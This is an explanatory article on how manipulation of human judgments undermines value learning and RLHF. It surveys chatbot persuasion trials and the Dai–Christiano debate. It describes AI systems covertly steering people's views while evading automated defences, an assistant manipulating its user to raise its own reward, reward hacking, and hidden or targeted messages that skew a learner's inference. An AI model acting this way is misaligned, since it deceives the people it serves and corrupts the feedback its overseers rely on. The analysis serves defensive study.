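# Manipulation of human judgment as a threat to value learning

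## Learning values from human judgments, and how manipulation gets in

Value learning means inferring a person's or group's values from their judgments, choices or feedback, so that an AI system can act on those values. A judgment is any evaluation that the system treats as evidence of values, such as a star rating, a choice between two answers, an approval, or an opinion typed into a chat window. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have relied on such judgments for years. The method works only as far as the judgments reflect what people value. If someone shifts a person's judgment by influencing what they read beforehand, a system that takes the judgment at face value learns values the person does not hold.

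### Why systems learn values from judgments

A reward function is a rule that gives every possible behaviour a score. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, start from the difficulty of writing one by hand. They treat even a hand-written reward function as just one source of information about what its writer wants. People often provide other sources by demonstrating a task, comparing two attempts at it, or switching a robot off in a panic.

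Most people can say which of two replies from a language model is ruder, even though nobody can state the one correct degree of politeness. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) say a main reason for collecting comparisons is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

Developers also write values down. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes a constitution for them, and Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that it plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic says the later training stages of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, aim for behaviour that fits the values in that document. The constitution has not replaced human raters, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the slightly older Claude Sonnet 5 lists "preference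 selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers.

Some training now uses an AI model in place of a human rater, and any bias the AI rater has passes into the model it helps to train. For mathematics and code, an automatic checker can often mark an answer right or wrong. Liu and colleagues regard these checkers as a complement to human feedback, because they do not measure helpfulness, safety or tone.

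### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. It starts with a language model already trained to imitate good answers written by people. Raters then see a prompt with two answers and pick one. In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices, a user asked who the president of South Africa is. One answer named Jacob Zuma, and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second.

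Engineers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a model that predicts how highly people would rate an output. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two answers, r(x, A) is the score of answer A, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The chance that a rater picks A depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer, and if they are far apart, the rater will almost certainly pick the one with the higher score. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. In practice, engineers take a trained language model, replace its last layer with one that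 outputs a single number, and adjust the whole model until its scores fit the raters' choices.

The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. A rater who likes everything a little too much therefore does no damage. Anything that pushes the rater toward A but not toward B does damage, because it changes the gap.

The last stage trains the policy, the rule by which the system chooses its outputs. Training adjusts the language model to get a high average score from the reward model, minus a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and optimizing for high scores will lead the policy to outputs that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can amplify errors in the judgments. Direct preference optimization, a popular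 alternative, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, but it assumes the same Bradley-Terry formula, so the same shifted choices affect it.

### Value learning as inference, and the missing term

All this is a special case of Bayesian inference, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The learner begins with a prior, a probability for each set of values the person might have. It then sees a judgment and reweights:

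P(values | judgment, input) ∝ P(values) × P(judgment | values, input)

The left side is the posterior, the learner's belief after the judgment. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to": the products still need scaling so that they add up to one. The last factor is the likelihood, the probability of this judgment if the person has certain values and has received a certain input. "Input" covers whatever the person read, saw or heard before judging. (Written this way, the rule assumes that the input by itself carries no information about the person's values. An advertiser who picks targets by their values would break that assumption.)

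Most systems use a likelihood with no input for influence on the person. Jeon and colleagues show that many types of feedback, from demonstrations to pressing the off switch, fit one pattern. The person chooses from a set of options, and the probability of each choice rises exponentially with its reward. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula plus a coefficient, β, for how reliably the person picks the better one. The prompt x in the Bradley-Terry formula does not account for influence, because it is part of what the rater is judging and does not describe how the rater came to judge it that way. A common refinement gives each rater a separate β, but this does not account for influence either, because a low β moves every choice toward a coin flip and cannot represent a push toward one side.

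This omission makes the learner vulnerable to manipulation. Suppose a message leads nearly everyone who reads it to approve of a proposal. Their approval is an induced judgment, one that the message would have produced largely regardless of the person's values. If the likelihood includes the message as an input, the probability of approval is about the same for every candidate set of values. It therefore cancels when the posterior is normalized, the posterior stays close to the prior, and the learner correctly infers almost nothing from the approval. If the likelihood omits the message, the learner counts the approval as evidence for whichever values would favour the proposal without any message.

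Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop a version of the repair for evaluators who see only part of what happened. In their example, a simulated robot hand hovers between the camera and a ball. An evaluator watching the video believes that the hand has grasped the ball, and approves. A learner that knows about this belief can attribute the approval to grasping, which the evaluator liked, instead of to hovering. This requires a model of how each input affects the person's beliefs. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify such a model exactly, so they look for conditions under which a looser one is good enough.

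### Manipulation, persuasion, error and bias

A message can change a judgment without spoiling it as evidence. In experiments for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) found that a chatbot can shift people's beliefs. They distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by how the influence works, and define persuasion as any influence directed at changing a belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Its aims are open, and it succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or degrades the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a cognitive bias or misrepresenting information. Deception, the deliberate creation of a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. They treat coercion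 separately because it forcibly restricts the person's options, and nudging because it rearranges how the options appear.

The same distinction matters when inferring a person's values from her judgments. If a diner is told that the soup contains peanuts, her choice will still depend on what she cares about, perhaps more than before, since she now knows what she is choosing. Good reasons tend to bring her judgment closer to her considered judgment, the one she would reach after good reflection and without manipulation. Manipulation makes her judgment depend less on her values. Some messages fall between the two. For example, a one-sided selection of true facts gives the reader something to examine but hides the other facts. Whether a judgment is mistaken because it was changed is a separate, contested question.

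Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. In their account, manipulation always causes process harm, but it causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the change is bad for the person. A value learner has reason to care about successful manipulation even when the outcome is pleasant, because the resulting judgment is no longer useful as evidence. The word "deliberately" in the definition is harder to apply to software. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists intent as one of four features that definitions draw on, along with incentives, covertness and harm, and reports no consensus on how to establish intent in a machine. The question of intent is less pressing for inference, because a judgment that a message produced is equally uninformative whether or not anyone meant to produce it.

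Random error and ordinary bias also make people's judgments less accurate evidence of their values. A tired rater who clicks the wrong button makes a random error, and the next tired rater may err in the other direction. Ordinary bias shifts judgments in one direction without anyone intending it. People react differently to the same medical treatment when a description gives its survival rate instead of its mortality rate, and the order of survey questions affects the answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that raters may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer.

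### Why more judgments do not remove a directed push

Suppose that n raters share the same values and score the same answer. Rater i's score is v + eᵢ + b, where v is the score those values support, eᵢ is the rater's own error, and b is the amount by which a message has shifted everyone's score. The average score is then v + b plus the average error. If the errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but b stays the same. More data therefore makes the learner more confident in v + b, even though the correct score is v.

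Comparisons behave in much the same way. Occasional random misclicks move the observed choices toward an even split, so the fitted gap between two answers is too small, but the better answer still ranks higher. A push of size b toward A changes the probability of choosing A to σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B) + b). A learner without a term for b will fit a gap of r(x, A) − r(x, B) + b and attribute all of it to the raters' values. If the raters prefer B and b is larger than r(x, B) − r(x, A), the learner will rank A above B.

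A learner that sees only a person's choices cannot always detect that the person's judgment is distorted. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a user who repeatedly picks among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results, but misperceives successes and failures at fixed rates. For every such user there is an undistorted user, facing options with different success rates, whose choices follow exactly the same probabilities. An observer who sees only the choices can therefore do no better than guess which of the two it is watching, however many choices it collects. The theorem concerns a fixed bias in perception, so it does not cover every form of manipulation. The same paper also shows that an observer who can deliberately make options fail can expose a confirmation bias.

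The usual quality control may not help either. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that current practice assumes that people have a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling many raters recovers the true signal. They accept this as a reasonable approximation where the criteria are clear, attitudes are stable and the questions do not distort the answers. Developers often drop or down-weight items on which raters disagree, which is sensible against random error. But a message that moves all the raters the same way produces agreement, so its effects would pass the filter.

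Ordinary bias also persists, but it is easier to correct than manipulation. A survey designer can randomize the order of the questions, or measure a stable bias once and subtract it, whereas a manipulator who learns of the correction can change the message.

### Three possible manipulators

The manipulator may be an outsider, such as a political campaign. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) counts data-driven political advertising among the forces that shape attitudes at scale. Suppose a campaign spends weeks sending a voter advertisements designed to frighten her about a policy, and she then rates two chatbot answers on that policy. Her rating enters the training data, even though the campaign wanted her vote and may never have thought about the chatbot. Another outsider might target the training data deliberately.

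The learning system itself may manipulate the person whose judgments it learns from. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and it gets more of that by soothing her worries about her health and supporting her unhealthy eating than by constantly encouraging her to eat better. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have found the result horrifying. This can happen without the developers planning it, as long as the system's actions can change Alice and her changed reactions then determine its reward.

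Whoever collects the judgments can shift them too. A hotel that asks departing guests "How much did you enjoy our wonderful new breakfast?" biases their answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, study this kind of influence for a constructive purpose. They show raters extra information, train them, or reword the question so that their choices better match the formula the algorithm assumes. The aim is to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves, and training that raters know about is hardly manipulation in the DeepMind sense. But a developer who wanted a particular verdict could use the same methods. Kanwal and Tran go further and call any elicitation of a preference an intervention in it, which would mean that even an honest collector has no perfectly neutral wording to use.

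The three cases differ in how easily a learner could include the missing input in its likelihood. A chatbot can keep a complete log of its messages to Alice. A learner will seldom have a record of the advertisements the voter saw. The collector knows the wording of every question but often builds the learner too, so the party that chose the wording also decides whether to correct for it.

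## How far chatbots move people's judgments

If messages hardly changed people's judgments, a learner could leave them out of its likelihood with little loss of accuracy. Since 2025, researchers have run large randomized experiments on how much talking with a chatbot changes what people say or choose. The researchers gave the chatbot its goal, so it acted much as an outsider's agent would.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

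Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in nine experiments, one for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country (the United States, the United Kingdom or India). Participants first placed themselves on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, the scale measured support for a proposal. In finance, it measured how they would split a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, it measured their preference between two invented supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer risks.

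The researchers then randomly assigned people to three conditions. One group chatted with a model instructed to pursue a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and to use specific manipulative cues. Another group chatted with a model that also had a hidden goal but was not instructed to manipulate, and was instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive. The control group turned over information cards instead of chatting. The cards also favoured one side, so the experiments measure a chatbot's effect compared with one-sided reading, not compared with reading nothing.

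A belief counted as "strengthened" if the person moved at least half of the remaining distance toward the end of the scale they already leaned to, for example from 60 to 80. It counted as "flipped" if the person crossed the midpoint to the side the chatbot or cards were promoting. The first measure of behaviour was a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to see a financial or health adviser. The second was whether participants gave up part of their bonus to donate to a cause, invest in a fund, or get a trial of a supplement. Participants learned only at the end that the causes, funds and supplements were fictitious.

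The paper reports its results as odds ratios. Among people who started out against the promoted side of a policy, 174 card readers flipped and 379 did not, for odds of 0.46. In the group whose chatbot had only a goal, 232 flipped and 276 did not, for odds of 0.84. The odds ratio is 0.84 / 0.46, or about 1.8. A ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot flipped people at the same rate as the cards. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the model told to manipulate and the second is for the model with only a goal. A star marks a 95% confidence interval that excludes 1.

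| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46* / 1.39* | 4.76* / 3.53* | 1.04 / 0.73* |
| Belief flipped | 2.10* / 1.83* | 3.44* / 3.05* | 1.42* / 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | 1.34* / 1.25* | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52* / 1.38* | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The effects were largest in finance. Among people who had favoured the other fund, 65% switched after talking to the model told to manipulate, 62% after talking to the model given only a goal, and 35% after reading the cards. Behaviour changed less than belief did, with about 40% of people in the two chatbot groups signing the policy petition, compared with 34% of those who read the cards.

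In health, the model with only a goal did worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. This does not show that people are hard to manipulate about their health, because the health cards were a stronger comparison. They were presented as reviews from a focus group, and they moved people more than the cards in the other two subjects did. Akbulut and colleagues also suspect that safety training made the model less engaging on health, and participants did rate it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable there.

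The researchers pooled the chatbot groups with the card readers to compare countries, so the results show how readily people in each country changed their minds or acted, not how much the chatbot added. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they strengthened their beliefs less often but committed themselves more often, both in principle and with money. More than half of the comparisons between Britain and America showed no significant difference, though Americans were more likely to strengthen a policy view and to donate. A correction fitted to British raters might therefore fail for Indian ones, and in different ways for ratings than for choices.

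### Why counting manipulative cues does not measure the push

Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model to identify eight manipulative cues in the chatbot's responses in the policy experiments. These included appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, blaming an out-group, and sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the user. The model told to manipulate used at least one cue in 30.3% of its responses, compared with 8.8% for the model given only a goal. Yet participants in the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes.

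People moved less toward the chatbot's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and changed their beliefs more in conversations where it blamed an out-group or sowed doubt. These are only correlations, and a chatbot may turn to guilt when the person is already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of tests they ran.

The language model's marking was also imperfect. It agreed with the reference labels on 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a set of hard ones. These errors could hide a real link between a cue and its effect. They cannot explain why the two groups had similar results, because that comparison depends on random assignment and what the participants did.

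These results count against a simple defence in which a developer scans each message for manipulative cues and gives less weight to the judgments that follow them. In the policy experiments, such a filter would have flagged the first model's responses more than three times as often as the second's, although both models moved people about equally. It would have missed most of the second model's responses, and it would have discounted judgments that followed appeals to guilt, even though those appeals were associated with less movement.

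Counting the cues in a message does not measure the message's effect on people's judgment. Estimating that effect requires comparing people who received the message with similar people who did not.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found a similar gap between tactics and effects. Some of their 233 participants read a made-up user's request, such as one for a fitness tracker within a budget, with one option that suited it and three that didn't: a product that might not exist, one that cost too much, and a low-priced one that led into a costly subscription. Others read about an emotional problem, such as criticism at work, where the harmful options included self-blame and avoidance. Everyone rated the options before and after talking for at least ten turns with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

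One of the three assistants was neutral. The second had a hidden scoring scheme that gave it 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option, and none for the good one. The third had the same scheme plus a list of established psychological tactics. In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the scoring scheme alone, 60% with the tactics added, and 28% with the neutral assistant. (The paper's abstract gives 62% for the scheme alone and 36% for the neutral assistant.) In the emotional scenarios, they switched in 42% of cases with the scheme, with or without the tactics, and 13% with the neutral assistant.

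The tactics did not increase switching, although in the financial scenarios they moved people's ratings somewhat further. In those scenarios they also raised the share of participants who mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, from 13% with the assistant that had only the scoring scheme to 29%. Both assistants had instructions to consider the user's vulnerabilities before replying, so this is not a clean comparison of manipulation with plain advice.

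This experiment is better suited to questions about values than a political trial, where nobody knows which answer a participant ought to give. Here the request specifies what the user wants, so a switch to the overpriced tracker is visibly a move away from those wants. But the user was imaginary and the participants had nothing at stake, which may have made them easier to sway.

An ingratiating manner is a poor guide as well. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had 616 people talk aloud with an AI about the merits of feminism. Sycophancy by the AI was nearly universal and affected how people experienced the conversation, but it was not associated with any change of opinion. (A trait that shows up in almost every conversation can hardly explain why some people moved and others did not.)

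### The political persuasion trials

The largest trials concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one or more of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. People rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after a chat averaging nine minutes. In the average condition, the chat moved them 9.4 points toward the model's side compared with a control group. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed 26.5 points.

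A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. This complicates the learner's task, because it could test a fixed message once and reuse the estimate of its effect, but every conversation is different.

One of the methods in this trial closely resembles RLHF. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the person, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies. For the open-source models in the trial, this increased the persuasive effect by 2.3 points. For a small model that could run on a laptop, the effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. The researchers deliberately targeted belief change, but the result shows that the technique developers use to learn what people approve of can also be used to learn what changes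 their minds.

Hause Lin and colleagues ran similar trials before three national elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. In the United States, 2,306 people talked with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the average shift there at 2 to 3 points out of 100 in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

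Accounts of the trial differ on which side gained more. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris and likely Harris voters moved 1.5 points toward Trump. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports shifts of almost 4 points toward Trump and 2.3 toward Harris. The accounts match on the other two countries, where 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles took part. People there who opposed a candidate moved about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they had firmer views of two very familiar candidates.

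Chatbots are now also more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched AI models against tournament winners, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Of the people who initially opposed the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it.

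Persuasion on this scale can reverse a majority. Suppose 40 people out of 100 support a policy and 60 oppose it, and all of them talk to an AI that argues for it. If 48% of the opponents change sides and no supporter does, about 69 people will support the policy. A system that took their answers at face value would learn that the group favours the policy by a wide margin.

### Learning from facts, or something worse

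Much of this movement seems to come from factual claims. Waldron reports that Lin's chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In the 2025 British trial, chatbots told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, while those simply told to be persuasive moved them 8.3. Chatbots told to use techniques such as moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's own moral outlook, did worse than those simply told to be persuasive.

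The contest with the debaters suggests the same conclusion. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without restrictions. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

Participants may have changed their answers because they learned something. If so, a value learner that discounted their later answers would discard its better evidence. But inaccuracies in the chatbots' claims suggest that learning wasn't the whole explanation. In the 2025 trial, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the claims as accurate. However, telling GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%, and about 30% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive conditions, compared with 16% on average.

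The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of volume rather than the cause of the persuasion. Telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. Falsehoods do not seem to weaken the effect either. In the contest with human experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally linked to persuasion, and the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied.

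Chatbots arguing for Harris and chatbots arguing for Trump each moved opposing voters toward their own candidate. Because voters were randomly assigned to a chatbot, those who got one had, on average, the same considered judgments as similar voters who got the other. If both groups had only moved closer to those judgments, they would have ended up closer together, but the chatbots moved them in opposite directions. At least part of the shift therefore depended on which side the chatbot took.

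A shift in judgment does not prove manipulation, because a sensible person who hears only true facts for one side will also lean toward that side. But the shift is reason enough for the learner to include the conversation in the likelihood. The trials cannot determine how much of any shift to treat as the person's learning and how much to discount. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it may include the effects of both persuasion and manipulation.

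### What lasts, and what people do

Most of the effect on political opinions fades. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the shift in Lin's American trial remained after a month, as did between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect in the 2025 British trial. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants from their contest again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A developer who collects judgments right after a persuasive conversation records the effect near its peak, and those ratings stay in the training dataset unchanged after most of the effect has faded. Asking again some months later would be an easy check.

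Chatbots may affect moral judgments differently. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short discussions with a chatbot shifted people's judgments of moral violations, and that the shift grew over two weeks. This does not conflict with the ten-month results, since two weeks is a much shorter period. Moral judgments are, however, the kind that a value learner would most want to rely on.

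Chatbots can change what people do as well as what they say, so a developer may not avoid the problem by trusting actions over stated opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this with 14,779 British adults and real petitions that required a name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign.

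The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mostly among those who did not. A signature from an existing supporter may be good evidence of her values, since the chatbot only got her to act on them. A learner would therefore need to estimate a separate correction for each type of judgment, rather than fit one to stated opinions and apply it to choices.

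All these results come from people who agreed to take part in a study and gave the chatbot their attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment preregistered in August 2026, found a much smaller effect. The topic was universal basic income, and the persuasion was hidden, whereas Lin's participants knew what the chatbot was trying to do. The result suggests that large shifts depend on a sustained, focused discussion, which people may seldom have with a chatbot in daily life. Disclosing the chatbot's tactics during the chat can also shrink the effect, and in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) it cut the average shift from 15.3 points to 3.3.

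The field result is only partly reassuring for value learning, because paid raters who compare chatbot answers are much more like the participants in the laboratory trials than like people going about their day. Raters have to read the answers, and they give their judgment right afterwards.

None of these trials had a system infer values from the changed answers, and the averages they report would not be enough to correct such a system. If an average shift of 10 points meant that everyone moved 10 points, the differences between people would remain, and the system could subtract 10 from each answer. But the same average could mean that one person in five moved 50 points and the rest did not move. Subtracting 10 from every answer would then make the unaffected answers wrong, and the other fifth would still reveal little about the people who gave them. The researchers could measure each person's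 shift because they had also asked beforehand, but a deployed system often has only the answer given after the message.

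## A message written to change someone's moral view: the exchange between Wei Dai and Paul Christiano

To correct one person's judgment after a particular conversation, a learner would need to know how the conversation affected that person, and averages from persuasion trials cannot show this. In 2021, Wei Dai and Paul Christiano debated whether an AI could know this when the conversation is about ethics, where people disagree about what a good argument is. Dai is a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, and has long written about AI safety. Christiano was first author on a 2017 paper about training AI systems from human preferences. In their discussion, the manipulator is an outsider, and the AI that learns from the listener's judgments is on the listener's side.

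### The attack Dai had in mind

The exchange took place in the comments under a story by Christiano about how AI development could go wrong. Dai asked what would stop the people in the story from going "collectively insane" while nations, political factions and individuals aimed AI-powered propaganda at each other. Christiano replied that the AI systems in the story were still good enough to defend people, so most would never encounter hostile messages.

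Christiano expected to ignore messages from strangers. Automated systems would read most other messages first, tell him what effect each was intended to have, and help him decide whether to read it. Senders would often have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm, so an attack would cost them something even if the defender noticed it only afterwards. He compared the situation to cybersecurity, and thought the problem might be too hard for civilization to handle but was not especially hard in principle.

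Dai then described an attack that he thought such a system would miss. The attacker tells an AI assistant to talk with Christiano in the attacker's name, possibly over a very long period. The assistant tries to maximize the chance that Christiano adopts some religion, ideology or moral theory and starts spreading it to his friends, while avoiding the attention of his automated systems. To Christiano, the exchange looks like a normal human conversation about philosophy or what people should do. It need not contain a threat or a factual claim that anyone could look up and refute, but it may well contain a false philosophical claim whose error neither he nor his AI can detect. Dai asked for a concrete sentence that the defending AI might say to Christiano on seeing part of this conversation.

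If the attack works, an AI that takes Christiano's new opinion at face value will start acting on the moral theory the attacker chose.

### What a fully informed AI would conclude

Christiano answered with a simple model. X is his considered judgment, the one he would reach after some idealized process of deliberation. X′ is the judgment he actually reaches, through whatever deliberation goes on in the society around him. His AI observes X′ and acts on X″, its best guess about X. M is the message the attacker sends to distort X′ and, through it, X″.

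His main claim is that if the AI knows everything the attacker knows, M cannot push X″ in any direction the attacker can predict. He called this easy to derive and left out the steps. Let K be what the AI knows before the message arrives, which includes everything the attacker knows. Treat X as a number, and write E[X | K] for the average value of X given K. The AI's estimate after seeing the message and the judgment is

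X″ = E[X | K, M, X′]

and the attacker, who has chosen M but does not yet know how the listener will respond, can expect it to be

E[X″ | K, M] = E[X | K, M] = E[X | K].

The first equality follows from the law of iterated expectations, under which the average of a well-informed future estimate equals the present estimate. For example, a forecaster who expects to raise a forecast tomorrow should raise it today. The second equality holds because the attacker chose M using only information in K, so the choice of message gives the AI no new information about X. Since the last expression does not contain M, every message the attacker could send leads to the same estimate on average.

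The derivation assumes that the AI sees the message and has the right likelihood for judgments that follow it. It also treats X as fixed, so it doesn't cover messages that change the person's values, a danger Dai had raised in 2018.

Christiano also claimed that if reading M shifts X′ in a direction the attacker can predict, the AI knows that X′ has become less informative about X. This is not true of every message. A warning about peanuts in the soup makes a diner's choice better evidence of what she wants. And if a message shifts everyone's response by the same amount, an AI can subtract that shift.

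The claim does hold for the kind of message Christiano was describing. Suppose M acts only on the judgment a person would otherwise have given, and leads many people who would have judged differently from one another to give the same answer. By the data-processing inequality, the final judgment cannot carry more information about X than the original, and it normally carries less.

### A worked example

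Suppose an AI wants to know whether a person values a certain policy, and starts with a belief of 0.5 that she does. Without any message, she approves of the policy with probability 0.9 if she values it and 0.2 if she does not. After the attacker's message, these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.85. (A message would have this effect if it won over about 82% of the people who would have disapproved and put off about 4% of those who would have approved.)

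If she approves, a learner that ignores the message calculates

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82,

and a learner that allows for the message calculates

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 0.475 / 0.90 ≈ 0.53.

The average also has to include the cases where she disapproves. Under attack she approves 90% of the time, so the learner that ignores the message has an average belief of 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.11, or about 0.75. The learner that allows for the message has an average belief of 0.9 × 0.53 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.50, which is the same as its starting belief.

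The message also destroys most of the evidence in her answer. The answer carries about 0.40 bits of information about her values without the message and about 0.02 with it, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Most of what remains comes from the few people who still disapprove. Disapproval lowers the learner's belief from 0.50 to 0.25, while approval raises it only to 0.53.

An attacker may be able to hide the message so that the learner cannot tell who has received it. If the learner assumes that 30% of people have, its predicted probability of approval is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.915 for people who value the policy and 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.395 for people who do not. The last two rows of the table use these figures.

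| Situation | Belief after approval | Belief after disapproval | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message, and the learner knows it | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Message sent, learner ignores it | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Message sent, learner allows for it | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Message sent but hidden, learner assumes a 30% chance | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| No message, learner assumes a 30% chance | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

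Hiding the message again lets the attacker shift the learner's estimate in a predictable direction, though by less than if the learner suspected nothing. The learner also misjudges people who received no message, because it partly discounts their honest approval. If 30% of people actually receive the message, the two errors cancel across the population (0.3 × 0.64 + 0.7 × 0.44 = 0.50), but the learner is still wrong on average about each group.

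If the attacker reaches everyone, 90% of people will approve, whereas the learner expected about 66%. The learner could notice the difference but not be sure of its cause, because 90% would also approve if no one had received a message and everyone valued the policy.

Even when the AI sees the message and allows for it correctly, Christiano's result shows only that the message can't shift the AI's belief on average. But an AI often acts when its belief passes some threshold. Suppose this one supports the policy whenever its belief is above 0.5. Without the message, it supports the policy 55% of the time. With the message, it does so 90% of the time, because an approval still leaves its belief at 0.53, yet its average belief is unchanged. With a threshold of 0.6, the attack would backfire, because after the message neither answer could raise the AI's belief far enough. An AI that requires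 strong evidence before acting is therefore safer against this attack, but an attacker who prefers inaction could exploit the same caution by making everyone's judgments uninformative.

### Does the defender match the attacker?

Christiano defended the premise of an equally informed AI by arguing that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. He thought this was clearest when the attacker generates many messages and picks the one it predicts is most likely to succeed, because a defender of the same ability can make the same prediction. Whether one AI can foresee another's influence in practice would have to be tested in experiments with human participants.

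However, an attacker with private information about the recipients can push an equally capable AI's estimates in a predictable direction without the AI noticing. Suppose the attacker has found out which people do not value the policy, and sends the message only to them. The AI sees the message and knows its effect on approval, but does not know how the attacker chose the recipients. Without the message, the AI would assign an average probability of 0.25 to these people valuing the policy. With the message, the average is 0.49, even though the AI has allowed for the message's persuasive effect. If the AI knew about the targeting, it could infer from the message alone that the recipient does not value the policy.

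The attacker's prediction is also easier. The attacker needs to know only that about 90% of people approve after reading the message. The defender needs to know how approval rates differ between people who value the policy and people who don't, because that difference determines how strongly an approval indicates that someone values the policy. Testing the message on volunteers would reveal the overall approval rate but not this difference, because nobody can directly observe the volunteers' considered judgments.

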